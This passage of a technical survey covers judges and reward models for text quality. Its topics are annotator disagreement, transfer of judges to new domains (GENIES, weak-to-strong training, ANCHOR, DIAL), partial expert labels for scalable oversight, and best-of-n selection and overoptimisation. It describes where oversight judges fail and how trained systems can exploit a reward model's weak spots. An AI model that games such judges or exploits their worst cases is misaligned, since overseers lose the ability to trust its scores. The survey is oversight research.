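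### Disagreements about meaning and standards

Three linguists scored the same ironic post 1, 5 and 2 for effectiveness, which shows that careful readers can disagree widely. The post answers a question about Iran making blogging a capital crime, and on the surface it defends censorship. The writer says their government doesn't allow free speech, "so I have to argue for this side", hesitates with an "um", and worries that someone might challenge the beliefs of "Our Leader".

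One linguist took the post literally, found it very weak and gave it a 1. Another gave it a 5 because they thought the irony made the author's real point more forcefully. Both gave it a 4 for cogency, so neither was simply a harsher rater. More votes would show how many readers notice the irony, but the average would still be that of a moderately persuasive post, which fits neither reading. Ng and colleagues report that sarcasm, irony and rhetorical questions were a common source of disagreement.

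The linguists also applied different standards to texts they understood in the same way. Some marked down arguments on trivial topics, such as whether Batman is superior to Superman, while others marked them up because they thought a strong, serious argument was harder to write about something trivial.

The copy-editors' labels show a similar pattern. Shaib and colleagues had all three editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 answers to web searches. The editors first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages.

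| Editors | Overlap of highlighted passages in articles | Kappa for the slop label, news only | Kappa, news and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Editors 1 and 2 highlighted the most similar passages, but their overall labels agreed the least. They seem to have noticed the same faults but weighed them differently. In the news articles, low information density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias all predicted Editor 1's slop labels, while only low density significantly predicted Editor 2's. With 55 texts, each kappa in the last column has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so the order of the pairs could be due to chance, though the lack of strong agreement is clearer.

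Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks worse when a label is rare. Rarity can't explain much here, because the editors called 36% of the texts slop on average. Two people who applied the label at random at that rate would agree on about 54% of texts. Editors 1 and 2 had a kappa of −0.12, which means they agreed on only about 48%.

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, ranked 18 language models by measurable habits such as repeated openings and excessive length. Visitors to a website also compared pairs of texts from different models and chose the sloppier one, but their votes were too noisy to confirm or contradict the ranking.

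### The effect of the question

Instructions to annotators can change ratings considerably. An earlier team had asked crowd workers to rate short debate arguments on all 15 dimensions of the argument-quality taxonomy by Wachsmuth and colleagues. Ng and colleagues had a new crowd rate 200 of the same arguments on the same three-point scale, but with simpler instructions and only four scores per text. Agreement with expert scores rose from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality and from 0.13 to 0.48 for reasonableness. The change of crowd workers may account for some of the gain.

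IBM's question about a friend's speech seems to capture effectiveness best, but the evidence is slight. Lauscher and colleagues' IBM-trained judge tracked GAQCorpus effectiveness scores only slightly more closely than the other scores, and judges trained on each GAQCorpus dimension did almost equally well on IBM's ratings. Large differences were unlikely because most of the GAQCorpus ratings came from crowd workers, who gave each debate post very similar scores on all four dimensions.

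The main evidence that the question annotators are asked matters less than the domain is still the finding by Fromm and colleagues that a judge trained on convincingness could predict ease of interpretation. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the perspectivist view, on which any change of question should reduce a judge's performance. Changing the question could still do some harm, because the transfers that failed changed both the question and the domain.

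The slop labels suggest that the two can't be fully separated. The editors answered the same question about news articles and search answers, but different faults predicted their labels. In news, the significant predictors were low density, irrelevance, bias, incoherence and an unsuitable tone. In search answers, the strongest were factual errors and poor structure. The search answers averaged only 55 words, so they may have been too short for some faults to show. But a judge trained on the news labels could still give weight to the wrong faults in search answers, even if the same readers had answered the same question about both.

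### One set of arguments, three panels

To isolate the effect of the readers, researchers need several panels to rate the same texts, preferably with each person's vote kept separate. Of the 24 collections for which Romberg and colleagues found individual votes, thirteen, including GAQCorpus and UKPConvArg, provide both averaged ratings and the individual votes. SwanRank and the two IBM collections are not among the 24, so researchers cannot use their public versions to check whether the raters fell into groups with different tastes.

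Few of the 24 datasets have annotators who represent a defined population. One records how arguments from social media changed the opinions of 637 people chosen to represent the US population, but it has only 100 items. Another has ratings by a representative sample of German internet users. A third has 24 annotators, balanced between liberals and conservatives, who read news editorials.

The best data for comparing groups of annotators is a set of 304 debate arguments. Three experts who had helped write the argument-quality taxonomy rated them first, and then 102 crowd workers did. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added ratings by 108 undergraduates with no experience in the field. They paraphrased the definitions because the original guidelines required expertise, and they gave each student ten arguments.

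Agreement on overall quality was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among the students and 0.14 among the crowd workers. Romberg and colleagues then calculated the average error, measured against another panel's scores, of a hypothetical judge that perfectly reproduces one panel's average scores. All scores run from 1 to 3.

| Panels | Average error on overall quality |
|---|---|
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.43 |
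| Students and crowd workers | 0.48 |
| Experts and students | 0.69 |

These errors can be compared with results from *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, which used the same 304 arguments. Always guessing the experts' average score gave an error of 0.45, and a simple model trained on the experts' scores reduced it to 0.37. So a perfect model of the crowd would predict the experts' scores hardly better than a constant guess, and a perfect model of the students would do much worse.

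This is the strongest support for the perspectivist view among these experiments, because the texts stay the same. But the error includes noise in the averages and any consistent difference in strictness between the panels. Romberg and colleagues plotted the experts' scores against the crowd workers' scores and found that the two still tended to rise together. A judge trained on the crowd's ratings could therefore be useful for ranking arguments by the experts' standard, but a pass mark set on its scores would be unreliable.

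The students' scores seemed unrelated to either other panel's scores. Some students didn't finish, and others rated the wrong arguments, so only 248 of the original 320 arguments received at least three complete sets of ratings. But the students agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the mismatch well. The students may have shared a different standard, perhaps because of the paraphrased definitions. A mistake in matching ratings to arguments could also have caused the mismatch.

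*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* also reports models trained separately on each of the three experts' scores, and even these experts differed in how easy their scores were to predict. For one expert, the model barely improved on a constant guess for most of the 15 dimensions, though it did better on overall quality. Another expert's scores were much easier to predict, possibly because that expert was more consistent or more influenced by surface features such as length.

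### Predicting more than an average

A judge doesn't have to reduce its raters to one number. It can predict the distribution of their votes. Let $q_k$ be the share of raters who gave a text the score $k$, and $p_k$ the share the judge predicts. Training can then minimise the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

which is lowest when the predicted shares match the real ones. For the ironic post, the target would be one third each on the scores 1, 2 and 5. An overseer could see from such a prediction that the text divides readers, which an average of 2.67 conceals.

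Training a judge to predict disagreement requires many votes per text. If readers are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, three raters will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, and the judge will learn from those texts that readers agree. With ten raters, this happens about once in 500 texts.

It is also unclear whether distributions transfer better than averages. Romberg and colleagues tested this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the votes must move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. For overall quality on the 304 arguments, they report distances of 0.16 to 0.18. But this distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two means, and the published differences are 0.43 to 0.69. Rescaling the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale would not remove the contradiction. The distances must come from some other calculation, so they don't show whether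 distributions transfer better.

A judge can also model individual annotators. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried three designs on a related task, identifying the human values behind an argument, such as achievement or security. They trained a separate model for each of four annotators, a single model with a separate output layer for each annotator, and a single model that received the annotator's identity along with the text. They inferred that annotators would disagree wherever the predicted labels differed, and compared this approach with models trained to predict disagreement directly.

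| Method | F1 for disagreement |
|---|---|
| BERT, separate model per annotator | 0.36 |
| BERT, shared model with separate output layers | 0.25 |
| BERT, annotator's identity as input | 0.32 |
| BERT, trained on disagreement directly | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on disagreement directly | 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |

Homayounirad and colleagues conclude that predicting disagreement directly works much better than the indirect methods. The gap may be exaggerated, however. The indirect methods scored higher on values with more disagreement, while the best direct methods scored lower on them. One would expect this pattern if one set of scores measured success at finding disputed labels and the other at finding undisputed ones. The task also concerned which values an argument appeals to, so the results may not carry over to ratings of quality.

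Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models of individual annotators do better on people who tend to agree with others, which fits the difficulty of modelling individuals. The models therefore do worse on annotators who often disagree, for whom an individual model would be most useful.

Individual tastes are hard to measure. Garbacea and colleagues, in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the chatbots from each user's votes. On average, these rankings had a correlation of only 0.043 with the ranking from everyone's votes. Garbacea and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall ranking is a poor guide to a typical user's preferences. But Roongta and colleagues point out that the average correlation was 0.43 when the same study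 used Elo, a rating system from chess. Such a large difference between two ways of summarising the same votes suggests that many users had cast too few votes for a reliable personal ranking.

### Whose judgement counts

Separate scores for each group of readers would avoid some of these problems, since a group provides more votes than one person. But a system that has to choose one answer still needs a single ranking. Suppose a judge predicts the following scores for two answers:

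| | Three experts | Ten crowd workers | Each group counts equally | Each person counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.50 | 2.96 |
| Answer B | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.35 | 3.32 |

Answer A wins if each group has equal weight, and answer B wins if each person does. A rule that protects the less satisfied group would also choose B. Lauscher and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight when they built the GAQCorpus test scores, so the usual single score also depends on this choice of weights, which is harder to see once the votes are averaged.

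Romberg and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from a defined population. This works well for a text with a known audience, such as a leaflet for patients, but less well for a chatbot that answers almost anyone. Even a representative panel can be wrong about whether the leaflet is medically accurate, so an overseer has good reason to give experts more weight or overrule the majority on such questions.

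Perspectivist modelling leaves developers to decide how to weight annotators' votes, but it can make that decision easier to revise. If developers keep the votes separate, they can change the weights without collecting new ratings. A monitoring system could also send texts to human reviewers when two groups' predicted scores are far apart, even if the average is acceptable.

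## Training a judge where people can rate and using it where they cannot

Experts, students and crowd workers can all give useful ratings of an argument, even if they disagree, but people cannot reliably judge some other kinds of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a model's good results on honesty tests mean that it will behave well after release. People may approve a wrong assessment written by an AI system, and a judge trained on their approval would learn the same mistake.

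A developer could instead train the judge on work that people rate reliably and hope that it transfers to work that they cannot. This is one form of what *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes as reusing human judgement across many cases. Transfer matters most here because the developer has no trustworthy ratings of the target work to train or check the judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer must predict how the judge will generalise without being able to measure it.

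### How far the analogy with genres goes

Training a judge on debate posts and testing it on restaurant reviews imitates this situation, provided that researchers use the review ratings only for the final test. They can then see what mistakes the judge makes and which training methods reduce them. A method that fails to carry over from debates to reviews will probably also fail on work that nobody can assess. Success is weaker evidence, since such work may differ from debate posts much more than reviews do.

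The analogy is imperfect because people can rate a restaurant review. If the judge does badly there, the developer finds out and can often fix it with a small number of new ratings. Zouhar and colleagues, for example, got most of the available improvement in COMET from a thousand biomedical judgements. If the judge did badly on work that people can't assess, the developer wouldn't find out and would have no ratings to fix it with.

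The errors in the ratings also differ by task. For a review, the judge is supposed to predict the readers' shared opinion, and averaging brings the ratings closer to it. On a task where most people make the same mistake, averaging preserves the mistake, and a judge that agrees perfectly with them makes it too.

A language model's pretraining data includes many human opinions about restaurants, so a judge trained from it can do well on restaurant reviews by imitating what people would say about them. Imitation is the wrong strategy for work that people can't judge, and a test on reviews can't distinguish a judge that imitates people from one that has learned a more general standard.

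### The GENIES experiments

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a collection of tests around this analogy, and they compare the approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before a flight. Each of the 69 distribution shifts pairs a source dataset for training with a different target dataset for testing. A reward model has to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better.

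Some shifts are meant only to be large, such as from cooking to mathematics, from English to Spanish, or from easy problems to hard ones. The shifts in quality come closest to the oversight problem. In one, the judge learns to prefer a program with one bug over a program with at least four, then must choose the better of two good programs. Other shifts test for a particular mistake, for example by offering the responder $100 to disobey the instruction.

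The main judge was LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. It handled many of the large shifts well. After training on Python problems, it picked the right answer to US history questions 84% of the time. (An appendix gives 90%, but the paper also reports that the judge reached 87% of its potential. If so, 90% can't be right, because its potential would be above 100%.) After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones.

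Judges trained on the same kinds of source data did far worse on many of the probing shifts:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Choosing the more probable response | Trained on target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Python code | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
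| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Echoing a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The last column shows that LLaMA-30B could learn these distinctions from at most 650 target examples, so most of the failures came from the criteria the judge had learned. It was right only 12% of the time when the instruction was to give an unhelpful answer, so it had evidently learned to prefer helpful answers regardless of the instruction. On ordinary questions, that preference leads to the same verdicts as checking whether an answer follows the instruction.

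Clymer and colleagues found that across all 69 shifts, the judge agreed with the rule of choosing the more probable response on 70% of target examples and was right on only 66%. The rule's accuracy on the training data hardly predicted how far the judge's mistakes would overlap with the rule's on new data (r = 0.2), which counted against their first suspicion that probability itself was the local cue. They suggest that fine-tuning instead picks up features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they call their evidence for this weak.

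### How the interventions were scored

A judge may do badly on a new task because its training doesn't transfer or because the underlying model isn't capable of the task. Clymer and colleagues separate these with a measure called *elicitation*. Let $S$ be the judge's accuracy on the target after training only on the source, and let $T$ be the accuracy of the best method trained on target examples. Elicitation is $S/T$, the share of the model's potential that the source training brings out. A second measure subtracts $Z$, the accuracy of choosing the more probable response, which needs no training on preferences:

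$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}$$

For the judge trained on Python and tested on requests for a wrong answer, elicitation is 42.4/95.2, or 45%, and differential elicitation is (42.4 − 18.4)/95.2, or 25%. Flipping a coin would give a differential elicitation of 33% on the same shift, so a positive score doesn't mean that a judge beats chance.

On the probing shifts, standard fine-tuning with LoRA had an average differential elicitation of 9%, barely better than the 8% for random guessing. On the large shifts, LoRA averaged 7% and random guessing averaged −24%.

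The team collected 15 of the hardest shifts into the GENIES benchmark and tested seven methods on it. Mass Mean Shift scored highest, at 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA. A method that always matched a judge trained on target examples would score 48%. Mass Mean Shift averages the model's activations for good responses and for bad ones, takes the difference between the two averages as a direction, and chooses whichever response lies further along that direction.

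Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA is less general than the averages suggest. About two thirds of it comes from one shift, based on the scores for individual shifts, which average slightly higher than the published summary. In that shift, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in testing. LoRA scored 0%, which implies that it chose the shorter response almost every time. Mass Mean Shift scored 63%, but random guessing would have scored 52%. On six of the 15 shifts, Mass Mean Shift's accuracy was close to chance or below it.

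Replacing about 1% of the training data (six of 650 examples) with target examples completely changed the judge's behaviour on most of the shifts tested. The length shift was harder to correct, and the judge still preferred short responses when 10% of its training examples contradicted that preference. A small number of trustworthy ratings from the target can therefore help a great deal, but some tasks have none.

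Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter judge correlated at 0.95 with that of LLaMA-30B, so a developer could use a small judge's accuracy to predict where a larger one would fail. But measuring the small judge's accuracy also requires labels from the target. Larger judges did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

The accuracies are out of date, since newer models have replaced LLaMA-30B, and most of the datasets contain some text written by ChatGPT. The contrast between large shifts and probing shifts is more likely to last, because a test can require a very different skill and still reward the same habits as the training data. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that people can do all of their tasks, so a model could pass every test by imitating human judgement. They add that a reward model used to train another system must perform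 well even in its worst cases, since the system may learn to exploit them (see "Selecting and training systems on the scores of a transferred judge").

### Training a strong judge on a weak judge's labels

GENIES gave its judges mostly correct labels on the source data. A human supervising a much more capable system may be unable to provide even those. Researchers imitate this situation with *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model takes the supervisor's place and labels examples for a larger one. If the larger model ends up more accurate than the small model, it has learned more from the labels than the small model's mistakes.

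Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether this success carries over to other preference datasets. They split each training set in half and trained a small judge on one half, using the dataset's own labels. They then used that judge to estimate, for every pair in the other half, how likely each answer was to be the better one, and trained a larger judge only on those estimates. They used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

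Three of the datasets, Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, concern helpfulness. The other three, Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, concern harmlessness. Each judge was trained on one dataset and tested on all three in its group. The labels differ in source as well as content. For example, people chose between answers for Anthropic's datasets, while GPT-4 generated UltraFeedback's preferences.

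The table gives pairwise accuracy for the Llama judges trained on HelpSteer3, with one row for comparison at the bottom.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large judge, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large judge, teacher's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large judge, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
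| Large judge, own labels of the dataset tested | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

On HelpSteer3, the large judge beat its teacher and came within four points of the version trained on the original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, it was right only 54.4% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would probably have worked better, since the longer answer is the preferred one in 59% of that dataset's pairs.

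As the table shows, most of the gap comes from the ordinary difficulty of moving a judge to another dataset, rather than from the teacher's labels. A large judge trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored 72.6%, about 18 points higher than the one trained on HelpSteer3 with the teacher's labels. With HelpSteer3's own labels in place of the teacher's, the gap is still about 12 points. Averaged over all 24 moves between datasets, the gap is 6.4 points with the teacher's labels and 5.2 with the original labels.

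The average obscures large differences between datasets. With original labels, the gap is about 8.4 points among the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 among the harmlessness ones. PKU-SafeRLHF accounts for much of that difference. Judges trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets scored 93% to 96% on it, while those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored only 88% or 89%. The paper doesn't explain this result, which makes transfer look easier on average than it was elsewhere.

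The paper's title also suggests a worse failure than its results show. The large judge matched or beat its teacher in 23 of the 24 transfers to another dataset. Its average lead was 2.4 points on unfamiliar datasets and 1.2 on the dataset it was trained on. However, its absolute accuracy didn't transfer, and a judge can be of little use even if it beats its teacher, when the teacher does barely better than chance.

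### Drift in the model's representations

Le and colleagues propose that a pretrained model already represents many features that matter for preferences, and that training on one dataset distorts them toward whatever predicts the labels there. This is a version of the local-cue view. To counter it, they add a penalty called ANCHOR, which keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its internal representations with those of the judge in training. For each answer, the penalty is

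$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{d\,n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert H_t - H_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $H_t$ and $H_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the final-layer representations of token $t$ in the judge and in the frozen copy, $d$ is the number of values in each, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the Llama judge trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring reversed the loss caused by the teacher's labels completely on Anthropic Helpful, by about two thirds on UltraFeedback and by about half on HelpSteer3 itself. Over all 24 moves, it reduced the average gap from 6.4 points to 5.5, a much smaller improvement than the Anthropic Helpful result suggests.

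Some evidence supports the proposed cause. Anchored judges' internal representations generally stayed closer to the original model's. The team also froze the judges and trained a linear classifier on their representations, using HelpSteer3's labels. The classifier reached 60% on Anthropic Helpful with the anchored judge and 55% with the unanchored one. Anchoring therefore seems to preserve information about preferences that ordinary training loses or makes harder to extract.

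But less drift didn't always mean better transfer. The strongest of three penalties kept the representations closest to the original but gave worse results than the weakest. For Qwen3, transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful failed at every penalty strength. The anchored judge scored 56.8%, while the unanchored judge and the teacher both scored 59.4%. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown drift to be the only cause, since their datasets differ in prompts, answers and labelling rules.

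### The two losses of DIAL

ANCHOR uses no data from the target. Developers usually have plenty of unrated target text, which Wu and Choudhury's DIAL method uses. DIAL starts with Gemma-2b, a small language model, and adds two outputs. One is an ordinary reward score, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on rated source pairs. The other, called the critic, is trained to distinguish source texts from target texts.

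The critic gives each text a number $d(e)$ based on the model's internal representation $e$, and training pushes these numbers up for source texts and down for target texts. The *domain loss* is the largest difference in averages that the critic can achieve:

$$L_{\text{domain}} = \max_d \Big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\,d(e) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\,d(e)\Big]$$

A further penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change between similar texts, because the critic could otherwise inflate the difference just by scaling up its output. With this penalty, the loss approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations.

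Training alternates between two steps. First the critic improves at telling the domains apart, then the language model adjusts its representations to make that harder while also lowering the Bradley-Terry loss. If this works, the representations of source and target texts overlap, while those of good and bad source texts stay separate. The hope is that the good target texts end up among the good source texts.

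Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer. The last column shows a judge trained on ratings from the target.

| From | To | Measure | Source ratings only | DIAL | Target ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formally rewritten posts | Original Reddit posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten rated examples | The whole safety dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
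| Fragments of essays | Full student essays | Pearson's r | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as a judge trained on ratings in the target language, without using any of those ratings. The conditions were nearly ideal, though, because the machine-translated posts kept the preferences from the English originals, and every good English answer had an equally good counterpart in the target language. In the test on noisy text, a language model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English for training, and the judge then scored posts in the original style. Both tests were built so that the wording changed but the definition of a good answer stayed the same.

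The essay test is harder and closer to the oversight problem. The judge learned from separately rated parts of arguments, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, each about 10 to 100 words long. It then scored complete essays of 200 to 600 words, which people had rated separately. DIAL closed only about 18% of the gap to a judge trained on essay ratings. A simpler method, which also trained the model to write the preferred source texts, reached 0.567 without any target texts and was slightly ahead of DIAL on Spearman's ρ. The paper gives no length baseline. On the ASAP essays, a different collection, word counts alone correlate with grades at 0.6 or more, so a correlation of 0.577 may be weak evidence that the judge measures quality.

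A small experiment with food shows more directly what DIAL can correct. The judge had to find the odd item in a list, for example one dessert among four fruits. A judge trained only on lists of fruit can succeed by picking whatever is not a fruit, but that rule is useless for lists of vegetables or sauces. Over 20 pairs of food categories, judges trained only on the first category got 32% right on the second, where guessing gives 20%. DIAL raised this to 56%.

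### What matching domains can hide

DIAL's domain loss uses texts from the target domain but no human preferences between them. If readers in that domain reversed every preference, neither of DIAL's losses would change, and training would produce the same judge. Its accuracy there would fall from, say, 66% to 34%, and nothing in the training data would show the drop.

Complete reversals are rare, but partial ones occur in real preference data. In the helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred answer is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs. In the harmlessness datasets, it is longer in only 34% to 43%, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safer reply. A judge trained on helpfulness and then matched to unrated answers from a harmlessness dataset could easily match the long answers in one dataset to the long answers in the other, and so reward the wrong answer in most pairs.

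Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in their food task. If the odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target, the model can match fruits with vegetables and keep using its old rule. They suggest using more varied target texts, which should make such shortcuts harder but still gives the judge no information about which target texts are good.

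Matching can also go wrong when the standard stays the same and only the share of good texts changes. Suppose a judge passes or fails individual texts and is right about every source text, 80% of which are good. If the target texts have the same distribution of internal representations, the judge will pass 80% of them too. If only 40% of the target texts are good, at least 40% of its verdicts on them must be wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves more generally that when the shares differ, closer matching raises the lowest total error a judge can reach on the two domains.

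DIAL's own tests largely avoid this problem because they use pairs with one better and one worse answer, which fixes the share of better answers at half in both domains. The unrated work an overseer collects from a new AI system may be mostly good or mostly bad, and the share of good work is one of the things the overseer wants to find out.

In the domain-adaptation bound (see "Three views on why a text-quality judge does or does not transfer"), matching lowers the divergence but can raise the joint error $\lambda$, which a developer can't measure without target ratings. The divergence a developer measures may therefore fall while the judge gets worse. In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, the two domains match perfectly, but reducing the source error increases the target error.

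### Partial ratings of the target

Unrated text alone isn't enough to determine what counts as good, so some evidence about the target has to come from elsewhere. One option is to help people or weaker models give better verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies one such method, debate, in which a weaker judge reads opposing arguments about a stronger model's answer before labelling it.

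Another option is to ask experts to judge only what they can assess. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's performance from *complementary labels*, which rule out a wrong answer without identifying the right one. For instance, a cardiologist may be confident that an illness isn't a heart condition but not know what it is.

Labels that only rule out a wrong answer can still be used to estimate a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge picks one of four diagnoses for each case and is right with probability $A$. An expert rules out one of the three wrong diagnoses, chosen uniformly at random. The expert then rules out the judge's choice with probability $(1-A)/3$. If this happens in 10% of cases, the judge's accuracy is about 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, even though nobody has identified the correct diagnosis in any case.

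The estimate depends on the experts being right about what they rule out, and on every wrong answer being equally likely to be ruled out. If no specialist can recognise a certain kind of mistake, a judge that makes that mistake will look more accurate than it is. The method would help with work that is too broad for any single expert, but not with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, on which the experts may all be wrong in the same way.

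## Selecting and training systems on the scores of a transferred judge

A developer who has measured a judge's accuracy on a new domain, or estimated it from partial labels, still has to decide whether the judge is accurate enough for its intended use. A judge that ranks two systems correctly on average may be too weak to train either of them, and one that reliably picks a good answer from 16 may fail to do so from a thousand.

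### Picking the best of n texts

*Best-of-n selection* picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to a prompt. Express scores and true quality in standard deviations from their means, and suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A text with score $j$ then has an expected quality of $rj$. The highest of $n$ scores averages $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, so

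$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality of the selected text}] = r\,m_n$$

The table applies this to two correlations for restaurant reviews, 0.633 for the jointly trained judge and 0.154 for the zero-shot judge (see "Argument scorers moved between Q&A posts, debates and reviews").

| Number of candidates | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum $m_n$ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 |
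| Gain with r = 0.633 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| Gain with r = 0.154 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

A text 1.12 standard deviations above the mean is better than 87% of unselected texts, while one at 0.27 is better than 61%. Choosing from 64 candidates with the zero-shot judge improves quality no more than choosing from two with the jointly trained judge. By this formula, the zero-shot judge would need trillions of candidates to reach a gain of 1.12 standard deviations.

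Both correlations come from small samples of varied reviews, so the estimated gains are rough. For the correlation of 0.154, the 95% interval corresponds to a gain from 16 candidates of between −0.07 and 0.60. Candidates for a single prompt tend to be more alike than reviews of different restaurants. If their quality varies half as much while the judge's errors stay the same size, the jointly trained judge's gain from 16 candidates drops from 1.12 to about 0.33, measured in the original standard deviations. The gain falls by more than half because the narrower range of quality also lowers the correlation.

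### Errors among the highest scores

The formula assumes that quality keeps rising with the judge's score all the way to the top. A correlation is poor evidence for this because it averages over all texts, whereas selection mostly uses the top few. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at quantile $u$ of the judge's scores for a prompt. The expected quality of the selected answer is

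$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the highest of $n$ random quantiles. With 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Suppose a judge badly overrates the texts in its top 0.1%. The winner comes from that group less than 2% of the time with 16 candidates, but 63% of the time with 1,000. The same fault would barely change the judge's correlation with people.

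Whether quality eventually falls depends on the distribution of the judge's errors. Gui and colleagues analyse a score that is true quality plus an independent error, with a limit on how good or bad a text can be. If the errors are normally distributed, adding candidates always helps. With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, the gain levels off. With still heavier tails, the selected text is eventually no better than a random one, because a huge score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent text. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced a downturn at all six correlations tested, though higher correlations made it later and smaller.

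Even normal errors can cause a downturn if they vary more for bad texts than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study answers that are either correct or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection first helps and then hurts. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at roughly

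$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For example, if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 23. The judge still ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72% of the time, so its pairwise accuracy does not reveal the problem. Transfer could plausibly create this problem, since a judge's scores may be erratic for kinds of bad text that were absent from its training data.

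Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and trained reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found clear failures only in code generation. In a separate experiment, the clearest failure came from changing the judge's input. When the reward model Tulu scored answers to maths problems without the problems in its input, the best number of candidates fell from 64 to 4, and by 256 candidates accuracy was six points below its peak. When a placeholder replaced the problem, the drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing information.

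### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means pushing a system so hard toward a judge's score that the score rises while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the standard experiment on it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality would have required many human ratings, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as real quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the pairs. They then selected or trained systems on the proxy scores and checked the results with the gold model.

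They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence, which indicates how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score $R$ followed

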